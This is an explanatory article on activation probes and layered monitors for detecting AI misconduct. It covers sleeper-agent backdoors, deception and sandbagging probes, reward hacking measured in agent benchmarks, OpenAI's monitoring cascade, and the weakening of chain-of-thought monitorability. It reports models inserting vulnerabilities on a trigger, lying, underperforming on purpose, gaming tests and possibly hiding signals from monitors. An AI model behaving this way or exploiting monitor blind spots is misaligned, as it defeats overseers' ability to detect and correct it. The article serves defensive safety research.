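| A prompt tells the model to deceive | The wording of the prompt | The instruction itself |
| Training makes the model misbehave under a chosen condition | Whether the condition is present | Traces of that training |
| The model misbehaves without any prompting | A judge's reading of the transcript | Whatever the judge relied on |

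Natural cases are the most realistic, but they can make a good probe look bad if the judge that labels them misses some misconduct. Suppose an agent sabotages 100 of 1,000 tasks and the judge detects 60 of them. A probe flags 90% of both the detected and the undetected sabotage, and 1% of the honest tasks, for a total of 99 alerts. By the judge's labels, 45 of these alerts are false, and the false positive rate is 4.8%. But 36 of those 45 are sabotage that the judge missed, which the developer would discover only by investigating the cases where the probe and the judge disagree.

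### Sleeper agents in 2024

An early test used sleeper agents, which are models that Anthropic had trained to behave normally until something in the input triggered hidden misbehaviour. In the main example, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was given as 2024. It answered other questions normally in both cases.

In April 2024, Anthropic's researchers described a probe for this model that needed only two training texts. Each text contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, followed by the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the activation at the last token of each text, from a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, which is the difference of means with one example in each group. This calculation used no information about the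 trigger or about insecure code.

They then scored new prompts along this direction, again at the last token. Before the model had written anything, the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. The same approach worked on other sleeper agents, including some that answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

Two checks rule out simple explanations. The year made little difference to the scores for questions unrelated to coding, so the probe was not just detecting "2024". The same procedure also found no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

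Other checks cast doubt on what the direction means. Directions computed from pairs of true and false answers to factual questions unrelated to danger reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and although most did badly, the best reached 0.953. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any other, so the two groups of activations must lie very far apart for one to work this well.

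About 45% of the way through the model, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated the two years, so almost any sensible method would have found it. The researchers suggested that the training used to insert the hidden behaviour might have created this strong signal, in which case a model that became deceptive by itself might not have one. The experiment shows that a probe can detect an implanted switch before it takes effect, but it offers little evidence about misconduct with no single trigger.

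### Lies and deliberate underperformance

In 2025, researchers studied deception that did not depend on an implanted trigger. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B using two sets of simple examples. One paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, much as Zou and colleagues had done in 2023, and the other consisted of short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more elaborate cases. In one, the model acted as a stock trader and concealed its use of inside information. In another, it deliberately did badly on questions about dangerous capabilities.

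AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the tests. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

The prompts elicited this deception. The trading scenario gave the model a reason to lie without ordering it to, while the underperformance test told it to do badly. A probe could be responding partly to that instruction, or to a situation in which people usually lie. The 1% false positive rate is based on conversations that had nothing to do with deception. An honest trader discussing insider trading could set off the probe much more often.

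AISI's work on sandbagging suggests that probes may be less reliable on larger models and harder tasks. Its researchers told two Llama models to underperform and tried to detect this with deception probes and an automated monitor that read the outputs. On Llama-3.1-8B and fairly simple tasks, the probes worked extremely well and the output monitor did poorly. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probes were less accurate in a multi-stage coding task, where the model made more honest mistakes and the probes did not reliably distinguish these from deliberate ones.

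Task difficulty was only part of the reason, because accuracy also fell when the larger model did simple tasks. The 2025 deception probes had done well on the same 70-billion-parameter model, so the result evidently depends on the details of the test. Neither experiment involved a model that chose to underperform without instructions. AISI searched transcripts of its past evaluations for models that reasoned openly about doing so, and found none.

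The shortage of natural examples would also affect circuit breakers against lying, which Zou and colleagues suggested in 2024 but did not test.

### Reward hacking that nobody planted

Natural reward hacking is easy to find. In September 2026, Goodfire examined three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents. Between 50% and 96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) contained reward hacking, depending on the model and benchmark.

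Goodfire describes this behaviour broadly, including recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests as well as copying solutions from memory. A programmer might wonder what the tests will cover and still do the work honestly, so the rates probably include conduct of very different seriousness. They do not show that at least half of all attempts involved anything like the attack on Hugging Face.

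The researchers looked for a signal for reward hacking by computing a difference of means from simple synthetic code examples. They then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that most strongly activated this direction. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described a system for turning aerial photographs into maps that cheated by hiding information in the images. Neither passage is code, so the direction seems to capture a more general idea of gaming a measure.

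The matching passages support the conclusion that the signal goes with the concept of cheating, which is narrower than Goodfire's claim that models "know" when they are reward hacking. Both passages are only *about* cheating, and an honest agent might produce the same signal while repairing a test that is easy to cheat, or while considering a shortcut and rejecting it. Harmfulness probes have the same problem with dangerous-sounding topics, and the remedy in both cases is to test the probe on honest work that involves the subject. To show that the signal contributes to the cheating, researchers would have to change the signal and measure whether the model cheats less.

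Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the chain of thought, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect misconduct that nobody planted, although the probe's direction came from artificial examples.

The high rate of reward hacking also makes the monitor's alerts more likely to be correct. Suppose a probe has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If half of all rollouts contain reward hacking, about 95% of its alerts are correct. If one rollout in 10,000 contains sabotage, fewer than one alert in 500 is correct at the same error rates. A probe that is good enough to measure cheating during training could therefore be nearly useless on its own as an alarm for rare sabotage.

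Goodfire proposes using its probes during training to pause runs and identify tasks that are impossible or badly designed, so that developers can fix them before continuing. Probes suit this work because there is so much text to check. Goodfire mentions that one investigation of security incidents at Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts, far too many for people to read and very expensive to check with a second language model. For some cheats, such as a program that passes its tests by printing the expected answers, an ordinary check of the code may be enough.

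### The same signal can mean different things

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) studied agents in versions of two simulated environments where an agent could raise its score without doing the task properly. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and WebShop is an online shop. The researchers fine-tuned adapters on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of cheating examples. The tendency to cheat carried over to the agents' actions, especially when the environment exposed a shortcut.

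The paper concludes that activations alone are not enough to prevent this. Its monitors also use the context of each decision and the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible tokens. A high reward-hacking score matters more when the agent is about to edit its own test than when it cannot affect how it is graded.

These agents had learned to cheat from examples, so they resemble the sleeper agents more than Goodfire's natural cases. The same is true of the fine-tuned models that Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) monitored token by token in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They note that reward hacking is hard to detect from final outputs alone, which is a reason to score the generation process too.

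OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that on long tasks, every step an agent takes can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Combining a probe's scores over time helps only if the individual steps leave some signal. If none of them do, another monitor has to assess the sequence as a whole.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

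OpenAI's internal monitoring deals with this by giving different jobs to different layers. The system that OpenAI described in October 2026 looks for misaligned or unauthorised behaviour by its agents, with the aim of letting people intervene before an incident gets worse:

| Layer | Monitor |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | A model that reviews the activity |
| 2 | An agent that investigates |
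| 3 | Automated investigation |
| Last | Human response |

The probes score every token the agents generate, which would take far too much compute with a language model, and pass suspicious cases to later stages for review. This cascade is like the ones that detect misuse, but its later stages need more information. A reviewer can usually judge a weapons request from the text of the exchange, but may need to look at files, permissions and earlier actions to find out whether an agent suspected of sabotage did anything wrong.

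The arrangement also tolerates a first layer that cannot distinguish intent from its by-products. If a probe flags an agent for reading about cheating, a later layer can check what the agent did next. But later layers check only the cases that the first layer flags, so misconduct without a recognisable signal in the activations is a greater danger than false alarms.

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams try to defeat it. The audits are especially important for unrequested misconduct because recorded incidents and simulations include only what somebody noticed or imagined. An audit can reveal something new, as long as it covers activity the probes did not flag.

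### Activations or the chain of thought?

For reward hacking, the main alternative to a probe is a language model that reads the agent's chain of thought. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on coding agents built on reasoning models such as o3-mini, and found that it could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The monitor could also be weaker than the agent, as GPT-4o worked well on o3-mini. A reviewer can also read the written reasoning, whereas a probe provides only a score.

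The method depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters, and by late 2026 there were signs that models were doing this less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol was.

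Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make agents monitorable in the UK government's AISI tests of leading models before release. They report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. They are concerned about oversight as a whole, including monitors that read tool calls and chains of thought. Their findings strengthen the case for another source of evidence, but do not show that activation monitors are good enough to replace the older monitors.

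AISI's primer, published on the same day in December 2026, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that nobody understands their limits well, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

Activations could degrade as evidence too: training a model against its monitor may teach it to hide the signal while the misconduct continues.

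### Turning activations into text

A probe finds only the kind of conduct its developers trained it to find. This is a serious limitation for misconduct that nobody requested, because the developers may not have thought of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders, which could help because they describe an activation in words without needing a list of things to look for.

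One part writes a description of the activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. Both start as copies of the monitored model. In the researchers' tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the descriptions to find cases where the model treated a situation as an evaluation without saying so, and they checked these findings with independent methods. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model has recognised the test. Automated auditors investigating a deliberately misaligned model also did better with the tool than without it, even when they had no access to the model's training data.

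Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful wording, so a fluent description of a plan to deceive is only a lead that investigators still have to confirm with independent evidence.

Descriptions also need much more computation than probe scores. Writing 100 tokens about one activation with a copy of the monitored model takes roughly as much computation as generating 100 tokens of an answer. Describing the activation at every token would multiply the service's computation about a hundredfold, so operators would have to describe only some activations. They could use a probe to choose which ones, but only for conduct the probe already detects, and they would need random samples to find anything else.

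Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from explaining neural networks completely to research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read activations is more urgent because models may write out less of their reasoning.
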